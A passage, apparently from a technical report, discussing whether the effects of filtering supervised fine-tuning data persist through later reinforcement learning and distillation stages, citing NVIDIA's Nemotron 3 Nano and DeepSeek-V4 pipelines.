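The score for following instructions rose by 31 points after SFT, so a filter that added one or two points would be hard to detect in the final model. The chat score rose by 9.5 points and then the whole gain disappeared, so later stages can also undo an improvement. Knowledge scores hardly changed, so any damage fine-tuning does to knowledge may be more likely to last.

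To compare reinforcement learning with more imitation, NVIDIA trained two copies of Nemotron 3 Nano. One made about five passes over the fine-tuning data, until it stopped improving. The other made about three passes and then went through reinforcement learning, and it matched or beat the first in every area tested.

DeepSeek's pipeline has even more steps between the fine-tuning data and the released model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tunes a separate expert model for each area, such as maths or coding, improves each one by reinforcement learning, and then trains a single model to match the experts. The ZGCM-1 team, by contrast, released and evaluated a model straight after SFT, so the filter directly affects the model its users get.

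Fine-tuning data can still influence reinforcement learning by determining its starting point. NVIDIA used the fine-tuned model's pass rates to choose tasks for the next stage, so a different filter would have produced a different set of tasks. To measure a filter's lasting effect, a developer would have to train one model with it and one without, then apply the same reinforcement learning to both. That doubles the cost of one of the most expensive stages, which may be why such comparisons are rare.
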